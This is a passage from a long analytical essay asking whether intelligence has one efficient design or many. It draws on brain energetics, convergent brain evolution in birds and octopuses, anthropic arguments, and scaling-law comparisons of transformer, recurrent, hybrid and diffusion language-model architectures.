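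Reversible computers would change the hardware much more. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, the inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, so it has lost information, and that loss dissipates energy as heat. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. Gidney (2017) notes in *Reversible Computation isn't Free* that reversible computation is in principle as powerful as the ordinary kind. But intermediate results pile up, and the machine has to store them or take time to run the computation backwards and clear them.

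Cooling alone doesn't overcome Landauer's limit. At 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is only about a quarter of what it is at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy pumping out the heat to bring the total back to the room-temperature minimum. Cooling does allow superconducting wires, which lose almost no energy as they carry a signal.

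Cannell doubts that reversible or superconducting computers will be practical soon. He also says that nobody can expect an ordinary algorithm to perform as well on a reversible machine, because reversible logic restricts how an algorithm can work. If so, the most efficient design for such a machine might look nothing like a brain. His conclusion can hold only while conventional hardware is the cheapest.

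### Efficient steps and wasted steps

Even if all of Cannell's energy figures are correct, they cover only the energy per operation, and a system can still perform far too many operations. Sorting a list of a million items by comparing every pair takes about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons, some 26,000 times as many as merge sort needs. Even a chip at the physical limit of energy efficiency per operation would use about 26,000 times as much energy sorting this way as it would with merge sort.

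Brains have this problem too. Someone who takes 10 seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head uses about 100 joules, at Cannell's figure of 10 watts for the brain. A chip can get the answer to about three significant figures with one 16-bit operation, which uses 150 femtojoules. The brain uses almost 10¹⁵ times as much energy, and very little of that difference comes from inefficient synapses.

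Cannell's claim about the brain's efficiency is limited to tasks that mattered in evolution. He leaves out the efficiency of learned skills and concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. His main example is vision. People recognise what they see within 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps from one group of neurons to the next. He infers that the cortex uses nearly as few steps as possible. Because he thinks the cortex applies one general learning method everywhere, he extends this conclusion from vision to the rest of thought.

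Even if he is right about vision, a process with few sequential steps can still take many operations, since millions of neurons can work at each step. And much of what AGI has to do, such as programming or tax law, is too recent for evolution to have prepared us for it. The brain may be as far from the best method for these tasks as it is for arithmetic.

Cannell's conclusion also depends on what "brain-like" means. He describes deep learning as reverse engineering of the brain and treats its success as evidence for his view. If the term covers every network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections, then transformers and recurrent networks are both brain-like, and his conclusion allows many essentially different designs. If it covers only slow, massively parallel circuits that keep their memory where they compute, his conclusion would rule out far more designs. But that definition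 would also exclude the transformers that now lead the field, which run on fast chips that fetch their weights from separate memory.

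## What separately evolved brains show

Crows, parrots, elephants and octopuses all learn, remember and use tools, and their ancestors separated from ours long ago. We can therefore treat evolution as several searches for efficient cognition and compare the results.

If there were ten possible designs for a clever animal, and evolution were equally likely to reach any of them, the chance that three independent lineages would arrive at the same one would be 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%. If there were only one design, the chance would be 100%, so finding the same design in all three would favour one design over ten by a factor of 100. Finding two essentially different but similarly efficient designs would refute the single-design view, at least for animals of that ability. But if the three lineages inherited their design from a common ancestor, they would match on either hypothesis, so the match would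 not be evidence about the number of designs.

### Small brains with many neurons

Mammals and birds last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Some birds have since become very good at solving problems. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) mentions a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists experiments in which members of the crow family planned for future needs and reasoned about causes. Even pigeons can make transitive inferences, such as concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B above C.

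These results were puzzling because no crow's brain weighs much more than 15 grams. Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues examined the brains of 28 bird species in *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Crows and parrots also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain than primates do. Only about 19% of primate neurons are in the cortex, according to *Apes, feathered apes, and pigeons* (2017). As a result, the largest-brained crows and parrots have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much bigger brains.

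Whole brains in the study held 136 million to 2.17 billion neurons in songbirds and 227 million to 3.14 billion in parrots, according to the veterinary news site MRCVSonline. The heaviest parrot brain weighed 20.73 grams, so it held about 150 million neurons per gram. A human brain has 86 billion neurons and weighs about 1.4 kilograms, or about 60 million neurons per gram. *Bird brains*, a commentary on the study, attributes the birds' small, tightly packed neurons to the demands of flight.

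At the neuron density of that parrot's brain, a brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 570 grams. The real weight would probably be higher, because density seems to fall as brains get larger, and the smallest parrot brain in the sample held about 200 million neurons per gram. Nobody knows whether such a brain would think as well as a person.

Weight is a poor measure of cost here because it matters a great deal to a bird but hardly at all to a data centre. The number of neurons is a somewhat better measure. Olkowicz and colleagues suggest that the high counts help explain the birds' intelligence. If so, bird and primate brains reach similar abilities with neuron counts that are not wildly different, and neither would have a very high cost ratio. Whether they count as one design or two then depends on how their neurons connect and learn.

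### Similar circuits, built differently

The outer part of the forebrain, the pallium, looks very different in mammals and birds. In mammals most of it is neocortex, a sheet with six layers of neurons, while in birds it looks more like a collection of clumps. A century ago this difference led anatomists to think that much of what birds do is reflex, as Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts.

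The clumps are more ordered than that. In *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain*, Stacho, Herold and colleagues (2020) used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in pigeon brains, and tracer chemicals to follow individual connections in pigeons and barn owls. They found that in the areas that handle sight, hearing and touch, some fibres run along layer-like bands and others cross them at right angles. Together these fibres form column-like circuits that repeat across each area, much as in the cortex.

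The grid is limited to the sensory areas. Fibres towards the back of the forebrain form an irregular patchwork. This region includes the nidopallium caudolaterale, which *Recent developments in parrot cognition* likens to the mammalian prefrontal cortex because it is essential for executive functions such as planning and self-control. Birds therefore seem to do some of their most demanding thinking in tissue that lacks the cortex's layout.

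This is good evidence that intelligence doesn't require six layers. It is weaker evidence for a second design, because the layers may just be one way to arrange the same connections. *The conscious crow* notes that the pallium of both birds and mammals has a core of highly connected hubs surrounded by specialised modules, and that the largest hub in birds is the nidopallium caudolaterale. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* questions what the layers are for, using evidence from birds and from reeler mice, a mutant strain whose cortex never forms proper layers. If a brain can do without layers and lose little ability, then other arrangements can replace them.

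Stacho and colleagues thought it likely that birds and mammals had inherited the repeating circuit from their common ancestor. Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, conclude from the way the circuits develop in embryos that birds and mammals evolved them separately. In both animal groups, one set of neurons receives signals from the senses through a relay called the thalamus, a second set combines them, and a third sends the result out of the pallium.

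The researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, and compared the order in which neurons formed with the known order in mice. In the main sensory region of the chick, the receiving neurons are among the first to form. In mice, other cortical neurons form before them, and the combining neurons form last. The circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. In mammals, the part that produces this circuit in chicks mostly produces smell areas and the amygdala, which is involved in emotion.

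Inhibitory neurons, which dampen the activity of other neurons, use much the same genes in chicks and mice, so birds and mammals probably both inherited them. Most of the excitatory neurons, which make up the three stations, differ between the two. The researchers compare this with the cerebellum, where their earlier work found that neurons form in the same order across species, as expected of an inherited circuit.

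Their argument assumes that an inherited circuit must still develop the way it did in the ancestor. A second *Science* paper of 2025, by Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues in Heidelberg, makes this less certain. According to AlphaGalileo's *Complex Evolution*, Zaremba's team found very similar neurons in two distant regions of the bird brain, although the neurons came from different places in the embryo. If a neuron's place of origin doesn't determine what it becomes, two circuits could develop from different parts of the embryo and still descend from one ancestral circuit. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues would call such cells convergent, so the dispute is partly about definitions.

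Labroots (2025) quotes Fernando García-Moreno, the senior researcher on the chick study, as saying that evolution "has found multiple solutions for building complex brains". His remark is about construction, so it doesn't necessarily support the many-designs view. Different construction methods can produce the same design, just as two factories can assemble the same car in a different order and with parts from different suppliers. If the circuits evolved separately, then evolution arrived at the same three stations twice, which slightly favours a single efficient plan for processing sensory information. If birds and mammals inherited the circuit, we learn nothing about the alternatives from finding it in both.

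Parrots are a clearer case. Primates have a large pathway from the forebrain through the brainstem to the cerebellum. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* describes a similar pathway in parrots that runs through a midbrain area. This area is greatly enlarged in parrots but not in other birds, so parrots probably didn't inherit the enlargement from the ancestor they share with primates. The proportions still differ greatly, with parrots having 1.6 neurons in the pallium for each one in the cerebellum and mammals only 0.26.

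### Eight arms and a central brain

Octopus brains evolved more independently of ours than bird brains did. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Any complex brain circuits that octopuses and humans share must therefore have evolved twice.

A common octopus has around 500 million neurons, within the songbird range, and roughly two-thirds of them are in its arms. Most of the rest are in a central brain around the gullet and in two large lobes behind the eyes. Each arm has its own nerve cord, which can control many of the details of a reach or grasp, and even a severed arm pulls back from a harmful touch. The central brain seems to send fairly general commands and leave much of the execution to the arms.

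No mammal or bird delegates as much control to its limbs as an octopus does, but this may have little to do with how octopuses learn or plan. An octopus arm has no bones and can bend at any point and in any direction, so controlling eight of them from a central brain would take a great deal of signalling. The distributed layout may be a solution to that problem, and it might be more useful for designing soft robots than chatbots.

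Octopuses show memory, visual communication and tool use, but their behaviour doesn't reveal how their brains produce it. Shulman and Bostrom compare such cases with chess programs, which beat people at chess but use algorithms that are hard to adapt to anything else. Octopus intelligence might be similarly hard to extend. Comparing octopuses with ravens or apes is also difficult, because most octopuses live alone and die within a year or two. A poor result in a test of social learning, or of planning over months, might reflect their way of life more than their brains.

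### One learning method for the whole cortex

If the layout of a brain is interchangeable, the learning rule is a better candidate for the core of its design. One hypothesis is that the mammalian cortex uses a single learning rule everywhere. The idea goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a fairly uniform structure. If the same kind of circuit handles sight, hearing and planning, it may learn them in the same way.

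Cannell extends the idea to the whole brain in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015). His machine starts with a rough architecture, an initial way of scoring outcomes and a general learning method, and acquires nearly everything else from experience. In the rival view, evolved modularity, people are born with many specialised programs, such as those for recognising faces or choosing mates.

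Cannell argues that the genome can specify every connection in a brain of a thousand neurons but not in a human brain, whose main visual area alone has about 200 million neurons. He infers that the genome describes a small pattern and repeats it.

His best experimental evidence is a 2000 study in which Sharma and colleagues redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. That area developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use it to see, though not as well as with a normal visual cortex. Some blind people find their way by making clicks and listening to the echoes, and they rely mainly on what would normally be visual cortex to do this.

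A critic in the comments objected that the same tasks end up in the same places in different people and even in different species, that damage to one place can cause a very specific disability, and that many newborn mammals can do complicated things straight away. The critic added that rewired areas don't work as well as the original ones, and suspected that general learning is only an inefficient fallback for when a specialised area fails.

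Cannell replied that an area may become visual simply because it is closest to the visual input, and that damaging hardware also destroys whatever it has learned. He attributed much innate behaviour to older parts of the brain outside the cortex, and cited experiments in which rabbits coped with losing their cortex much better than large primates did. These replies explain the consistent map fairly well. The rewired ferrets' poorer vision could be a result of the surgery, as he suggested, or a sign that visual cortex has some innate preparation for sight, and the experiment doesn't show which.

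Even a uniform cortex would be only part of the design. Cannell lists five other major systems, including the cerebellum, which has a simpler circuit; the hippocampus, which stores recent experiences; and the basal ganglia, which he thinks select actions and route information between areas of cortex. Every vertebrate has basal ganglia, so birds and mammals presumably inherited them from a common ancestor, and their brains evolved less independently than the differences in the pallium suggest.

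Cannell also notes that a wide variety of learning algorithms develop features like those of the cortex when trained on suitable sensory data. He takes this as proof that one learning algorithm is enough. But the finding supports the many-designs view at least as well, because several algorithms arrive at the same features. It also means we can't identify the brain's algorithm from the features the brain has learned.

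Birds could help show whether there is more than one efficient design. If they use the mammalian learning rule in differently arranged tissue, the two lineages share one core, but if they reach similar abilities with another rule, there are at least two designs. Neuroscientists can't yet say which is true because they don't agree on the rule in either group. Cannell admits that there is little consensus on how the brain does the equivalent of tracing an error back to the weights that caused it, as artificial networks do.

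### Why our own existence proves little

Shulman and Bostrom contrast two hypotheses about how intelligence evolves. Under Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, and a smooth path of small improvements leads to the human level, so most planets with life eventually have intelligent beings. Under Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are so rare that intelligent beings evolve on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Anyone who can ask the question must live where intelligence evolved, so our existence seems to fit both hypotheses equally well.

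Philosophers disagree about whether the evolution of intelligence on Earth is evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this fact favours neither hypothesis. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers. Someone who began with equal confidence in both hypotheses would then consider Non-hard Intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

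Other lineages provide evidence even without the second assumption, because observers need intelligent ancestors but could exist without intelligence evolving in crows. Shulman and Bostrom explain the reasoning with echolocation. Suppose it evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. Finding it on Earth makes the second 100 times as likely as the first. Similarly, tool use in crows and octopuses is evidence against the idea that evolving such animals from ones with simple nervous systems takes extraordinary luck.

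This solves only part of the problem, because the luck could lie in something all these animals share. According to Shulman and Bostrom, nervous systems evolved only once. Eyes show how much a common ancestor can contribute. Human, octopus and fly eyes are very different, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Shulman adds in a set of slides that the ancestor's brain architecture may have been unusually easy to extend. Every clever animal would then be a variant of one lucky design, and there could be other designs that no animal on Earth ever had.

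The argument also concerns how hard intelligence is to reach, which is a different question from how many ways there are to reach it. Non-hard Intelligence combines two claims, that many algorithms produce intelligence and that they are easy to find. But a single algorithm would be just as easy to find if a series of small improvements led to it, and several lineages would then find it.

Designs other than ours may be able to reach the human level, even though no other lineage has. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first species to reach this level may prevent a second. People have caused mass extinctions, including those of all the other human species, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. Natural selection also doesn't necessarily favor intelligence. Cleverer animals may need more energy and take longer to mature, and in a dangerous environment they may die before they benefit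 from learning.

Shulman and Bostrom call an evolutionary step hard if it would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. On the rare planets that complete several hard steps in time, the steps tend to be spaced fairly evenly over billions of years, however unlikely each one is. Two hard steps in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees would therefore be a strange coincidence. There was probably at most one, though it could have been extremely unlikely.

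### From neurons to machines

Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, and all of them flap their wings. Airliners fly without flapping, but none of the three lineages could grow a propeller or a jet engine, so their shared design reflected the limits of living bodies. Someone in 1800 might have concluded instead that flapping was the only efficient way to fly, because with ten equally reachable designs, the chance of all three lineages matching would be only 1%.

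Separately evolved brains share several limits. They all use neurons, which are slow, and have limited energy. Each brain has to grow from a genome, and every intermediate form in its evolution had to survive and reproduce. A data centre can train thousands of copies of a network at once and merge what they have learned, but no animal could do this.

Evolution may also have missed designs that neurons could run. Shulman and Bostrom describe how the first kind of nervous system to appear could fill the available niches and leave no room for a better kind. They note that engineers can get stuck in a similar way, although engineers are better than evolution at switching to a new approach.

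Evidence of variety among brains therefore applies to machines better than evidence of uniformity. If birds and mammals turned out to learn by two different rules, engineers could try both, though one might be far less efficient than the other on a chip. Even if birds and mammals turned out to share one rule, a machine without neurons could still use another.

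## How different neural architectures compare at equal cost

Researchers often change one part of a neural network's design and train it again, which they can't do with a crow's brain. They train both architectures on the same text with the same amount of compute and see which one predicts new text better. These comparisons measure how much more compute one architecture needs than the other, but only to reach a certain level of prediction or a test score, which is much easier than reaching AGI.

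### How each architecture processes text

To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), a language model has to combine information from different places in the text. The main architectures differ mostly in how they do this.

Transformers use attention. In each attention layer, every token has three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and the better a key matches, the more of that token's value goes into the result. The model keeps all the keys and values in a cache, so it can look up any earlier token directly, but both the cache and the work per token grow with the length of the text. The layer makes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 2 million for a text of 2,000.

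A recurrent network processes tokens in order and keeps a fixed-size running summary of them, called its state. Each new token therefore takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, had to process its training text one token at a time, which makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. Newer recurrent networks, including state-space models such as Mamba, use simpler, linear updates that a chip can combine in parallel.

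The updates also differ in how they treat old information. Suppose a text says that the red box holds 5 coins and later that it holds 7. The simplest linear update adds each new value to what the state already stores under that key, so looking up "red box" gives 12. The delta rule erases the old entry first, so the lookup gives 7. Gated DeltaNet, one of the leading recurrent layers, combines the delta rule with a gate that lets old entries fade.

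Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Olmo Hybrid* that a standard attention layer needs 512 mebibytes of cache for a text of about 32,000 tokens. A Gated DeltaNet layer, which is recurrent, needs 1.05 mebibytes, or 485 times less. Transformers can shrink the cache by sharing keys and values between parts of a layer, but a common version of this still needs 121 times as much memory as the Gated DeltaNet layer.

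Hybrids combine recurrent and attention layers, often in a ratio of three to one. Only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so on long texts a hybrid with this ratio uses about a quarter of the memory of a pure transformer. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) reports roughly this reduction at 128,000 tokens.

Diffusion language models usually keep the transformer's layers but learn to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next token. To write, a diffusion model starts with all blanks and fills in several on each pass. In the simplest version, writing 1,000 tokens in 100 passes means processing 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary transformer with a cache processes each token once. The diffusion model may still finish sooner, because it needs only 100 sequential steps and a chip can process all the tokens in a step together.

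### When a cost ratio stays fixed and when it grows

Even a perfect predictor would sometimes guess the next word wrong, so part of a language model's error is irreducible. The rest usually falls with training compute *C* roughly as

error = *A* × *C*^(−*a*)

where *a* is the scaling exponent. A larger *a* means that the error falls faster, and a smaller *A* means that it is lower at every budget.

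First suppose two designs have the same exponent, 0.05, but one has an *A* that is 3.5% higher. That design needs 1.035^(1/0.05) = 1.035²⁰ times as much compute to reach the same error, which is almost exactly twice as much. *C* cancels out, so the ratio is the same whether the other design uses 10²⁰ operations or 10³⁰. When exponents are this small, making up even a small difference in error takes a lot more compute. If *A* were 10% higher, the ratio would be 6.7.

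Now suppose the exponents are 0.050 and 0.045 and the two designs have equal error at 10²⁰ operations. If the better design uses *C* operations, the worse one needs (*C*/10²⁰)^(1/9) times as many to match it, since 0.050 ÷ 0.045 is 1 + 1/9.

| Operations used by the better design | Operations needed by the worse design | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 5.1 × 10²² | 1.0 × 10²³ | 2 |
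| 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 |
| 10²⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10 |
| 10³⁰ | 1.3 × 10³¹ | 13 |

Both designs count towards N(2) until the one that scales better uses about 500 times as much compute as at the crossing point, after which only that one counts. Below the crossing point, the other design is more efficient. It needs only 46% as many operations to match what the design that scales better achieves with 10¹⁷, so a laboratory that ran only small tests would pick the wrong design.

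If all good architectures had the same exponent, several could stay within a small factor of each other however large budgets grew. Even slight differences in exponent would shrink the number of efficient designs towards one as budgets grew, unless AGI needed so little compute that the gap was still small. In 2022 Yi Tay and colleagues at Google compared ten architectures and found that the best one at one size was often not the best at another. Newer architectures have since replaced most of those ten, so recent comparisons are better evidence.

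### Recurrent networks against transformers

The LSTM is the clearest case of a design that fell behind. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small LSTMs and transformers on web text and compared the compute each needed to reach the same reducible error. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer at an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much at 2.5. They extrapolate that it would need about 77 times as much at the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared. Changes to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 barely changed its scaling exponent.

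This looks like a difference in *a*, but the largest transformer in the experiment had only 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain single-layer LSTM because it did better than a two-layer one in their tests. They found little published work on how to scale LSTMs and note that better settings could narrow the gap or change the exponent. An extrapolation from networks this small might be far off, although two earlier estimates, 60 times and 20 to 50 times, are similar.

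Newer recurrent networks do far better. xLSTM is a modern descendant of the LSTM, and its own developers tested it against transformers in 672 training runs, with networks of 80 million to 7 billion weights and training budgets of 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² operations. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) report in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* that xLSTM had the lower error at every budget where they compared the two.

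Their suggested explanation is that, at a given size, the best xLSTM and transformer models have about the same error, but xLSTM's way of combining tokens takes less compute. A builder can use the saved compute for a larger network, and the advantage grows with the length of the training texts. xLSTM also runs faster. With a text of 16,000 tokens, it took 30–50% less time than a transformer of the same size to produce the first new token. After that, even the largest xLSTM in the test produced tokens faster than the smallest transformer.

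However, the exponents in the same study are slightly better for the transformer. At 22 training tokens per weight, close to the best ratio for a transformer, they are 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. If xLSTM's error were 1% lower at 10²² operations, the transformer would need 28 times as much compute to catch up. At 110 tokens per weight, the exponents differ by only 0.001, and it would need 21,000 times as much. So the transformer might overtake xLSTM just beyond the range of the tests, or only with thousands of times more compute.

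These fits also don't subtract the irreducible error, and subtracting it can change an exponent a lot. Gundlach and colleagues, who did subtract it, got an exponent of 0.093 for their transformer. The exponents of 0.050 and 0.047 therefore don't show which design is better at very large budgets.

The test conditions may have helped xLSTM. Beck and colleagues trained both architectures with a recipe from an earlier xLSTM model. Their transformer followed Llama 2, a design from 2023, and they measured only how well the networks predict text. A transformer with a training recipe tuned for it and a form of attention that needs less compute might match xLSTM. Even so, xLSTM, a recurrent network, kept up with transformers over more than four orders of magnitude instead of falling steadily behind.

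### Hybrids at larger scale

Merrill and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, used Gated DeltaNet in place of three quarters of the attention layers in Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion weights. The layers they removed covered only the most recent few thousand tokens, which takes less compute than full attention. They kept the rest of the model and its training as similar as they could. The hybrid matched the transformer's error on web text with 35% fewer training tokens, and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. It saved the same percentages of compute.

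If we take the hybrid as the lowest-cost design, the transformer's cost ratio is 1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54 for predicting text and 1 ÷ 0.51 = 1.96 for MMLU. The transformer is within a factor of 2 of the hybrid on both measures, though only barely on MMLU.

After the full course of training, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on a harder version of MMLU (41.7 against 37.2) but lower on a programming test (16.8 against 17.7). On a test with texts of 64,000 tokens, the best version of the hybrid scored 85.0 and the transformer 70.9. That version handled the positions of tokens in a new way. When the hybrid handled positions the same way as the transformer, it scored 76.9, so more than half of its lead depended on the new method.

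To see how the gap changes with scale, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller networks with roughly 60 million to 1 billion weights and fitted a more detailed law:

error = *E* + *A* ÷ *N*^α + *B* ÷ *D*^β

*E* is the irreducible error, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The exponents of the different architectures were indistinguishable. With both exponents fixed at 0.22 for every architecture, *B* was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. By this fit, the transformer needs (94.9 ÷ 83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as much text as the hybrid to bring the last term down to the same level, at every scale.

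They also project that the hybrid's saving in text will rise from 1.3 times at 1 billion weights to 1.9 times at 70 billion, but this projection lets the exponents differ, and the data don't show that they do. It puts the hybrid's error 0.042 below the transformer's at 10²² operations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 below to 0.06 above. A fixed ratio a little below 2 fits the evidence about as well as a growing one.

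The Chinese company Moonshot AI got similar results with its own hybrid. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared it with a pure transformer and a hybrid that used Gated DeltaNet. All three models had 48 billion weights, used 3 billion of them for each token, and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. On the harder version of MMLU, Kimi Linear scored 51.0, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid 47.9 and the transformer 47.2. Kimi Linear's cache was up to 75% smaller than the transformer's, and with a million-token text it could generate up to six times as many tokens per second.

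According to the paper's summary, Kimi Linear beat full attention on all the tasks, but the detailed results include exceptions, such as two long-text tests where the transformer scored higher (36.1 to 35.0 and 60.5 to 58.8). Kimi Linear still had the higher average across the long-text tests, at 54.5 to 52.2. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) also reports that another family of hybrids consistently beat pure attention across a range of training budgets.

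Moonshot's Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion weights, was near the frontier when it came out in 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the model's released configuration has 69 recurrent layers and 24 attention layers. Kimi K3 shows that hybrids can work beyond small experiments, but we can't calculate its cost ratio without a transformer of the same size trained in the same way.

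### Why exponents might not depend on architecture

Merrill and colleagues explain the equal exponents with a simple theory of learning that other researchers proposed in 2023. It treats language as a huge number of small tasks, such as closing a bracket or completing the name of a capital city. A few tasks are very common and most are rare. The *k*-th most common one has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). (This α is a property of the text and differs from the exponent in the law above.)

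Suppose a network learns a task once it has seen *T* examples of it. After *D* training tokens it has learned all the tasks down to some rank *K*, where *D* × *K*^(−(α+1)) is roughly proportional to *T*. The error that remains comes from the rarer tasks and is proportional to *K*^(−α), which means that it is also proportional to

(*T* ÷ *D*)^(α ÷ (α+1))

The architecture affects only *T*. If one design needs twice as many examples of each task as another, it needs exactly twice as much text to reach the same error, at any scale. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use, an architecture can't represent some tasks properly, so the network may have to memorise many separate cases. Memorising them raises the number of examples it needs but doesn't change the exponent.

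Under this theory, architectures that start close together stay close together, which supports the many-designs view if we count architectures as designs. But the result depends on the handicap being equally large for common and rare tasks. If a design needed twice as many examples for common tasks and ten times as many for rare ones, it would fall further behind as training went on. That may be why the LSTM fell behind, though the LSTM experiments didn't test this.

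### Diffusion models when text runs short

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion models with standard autoregressive models, which predict the next token, on a limited supply of text. The autoregressive models did better when there was enough fresh text for the available compute. But when the models had to train on the same text many times, the autoregressive models soon stopped improving and began to memorise it, while the diffusion models kept improving.

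One likely reason is that repeating a sentence in training gives a diffusion model a new prediction task. A next-token model makes the same ten predictions from the same context each time it trains on a ten-token sentence, whereas a diffusion model fills in blanks, which can be placed in 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 different ways.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) traces most of diffusion models' advantage on scarce text to the random hiding of tokens. Next-token models matched or beat the diffusion models when they were trained with similar tricks: dropout, which randomly disables parts of a model's input or network during training, and a method that keeps the weights small. If the advantage came from the diffusion objective itself, there would be two designs on the Pareto frontier, one for builders short of compute and one for builders short of text.

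So the advantage seems to come from a component that either design can use. Diffusion may still have other strengths, such as speed, but these results are only weak evidence that developers with little training text need a different kind of model.

### What each architecture can't do

Average error can hide large differences on particular tasks, and some of these differences follow from proofs.

A network with a fixed-size state can't repeat an arbitrarily long text, because it needs at least *n* bits of memory to reproduce any string of *n* bits. A transformer avoids this limit because its cache grows with every token.

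In practice, recurrent layers have trouble long before they reach this limit. One Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 550,000 16-bit numbers, or 8.8 million bits, which is enough in principle for roughly half a million random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Yet *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that recurrent models retrieve facts from a text less reliably than transformers of the same size, and it treats matching transformers on texts of about 4,000 tokens as a goal for future models. Its tests can't show whether the network fails to store the fact or fails to read it back. If the problem is how these layers use their state, a better update rule could fix it without a larger memory.

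Transformers have the opposite weakness. For example, the task might be to say where one of five cups ends up after a series of swaps, each between two cups. A recurrent network can update the positions after each swap. A transformer processes all the tokens at once through a fixed number of layers, so it can't take one step per swap when the series is long. Merrill and colleagues cite a proof that, if a widely believed conjecture about parallel computation is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task in a single pass for series of every length.

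Some recurrent networks can't do it either. In the original Gated DeltaNet, an update can average two entries in the state, turning (3, 7) into (5, 5), but it can't exchange them. Doubling one term in the formula lets it produce (7, 3). In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, a purely recurrent network without this change was right only 21–22% of the time after 64 or 128 updates, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible answers. The change made it nearly perfect.

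The transformer did better at recall, however. The task was to read out one bit from a list, and the transformer was nearly perfect at every length. The recurrent network was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%.

A third task needs both abilities. Suppose each cup hides the number of a locker. After the swaps, we have to say what is in the locker whose number is under the first cup. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this for lists of any length, that a pure recurrent network can't, and that a pure transformer can't either if the conjecture is true. Their trained hybrid was almost perfect at every length they tested, while the two pure networks got worse as the lists grew.

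Proofs like these cover only a single pass, so they don't rule out the pure designs. A transformer that writes down the positions after every swap can read them back and needs to make only one swap at a time. For a hundred swaps it might have to write a hundred lines, which is slower but possible. In a whole system, a limit of this kind means extra computation, and we would have to measure how much it adds on the tasks that define AGI.

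The ability to track swaps may add little on ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues found that Gated DeltaNet improved with scale in almost the same way with and without the doubled term, and Zhang and colleagues got their good results without it. So swap tracking is probably not the main reason that hybrids predict text so efficiently. Hybrids also have weaknesses. In *Physics of Language Models*, none of the hybrids became reliable at two-hop reasoning (combining two separate facts), though the paper reports this outcome without details of the runs.

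### Several designs or one merged design

Part of the difference between these architectures is notation. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that we can rewrite linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, as a recurrent network. If each key and value has *d* numbers, the network's state has *d*² + *d* numbers, or 16,512 when *d* is 128. Linear attention and its recurrent version therefore count as one design.

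Zhang and colleagues go further and write 13 mechanisms in one general form, including ordinary attention, Mamba's successor and Gated DeltaNet. Each mechanism adds up the values of earlier tokens, but they weight those values differently. The shared form doesn't make them equally practical. Ordinary attention would need an infinitely large state to run as a recurrent network, so no real machine could run it that way.

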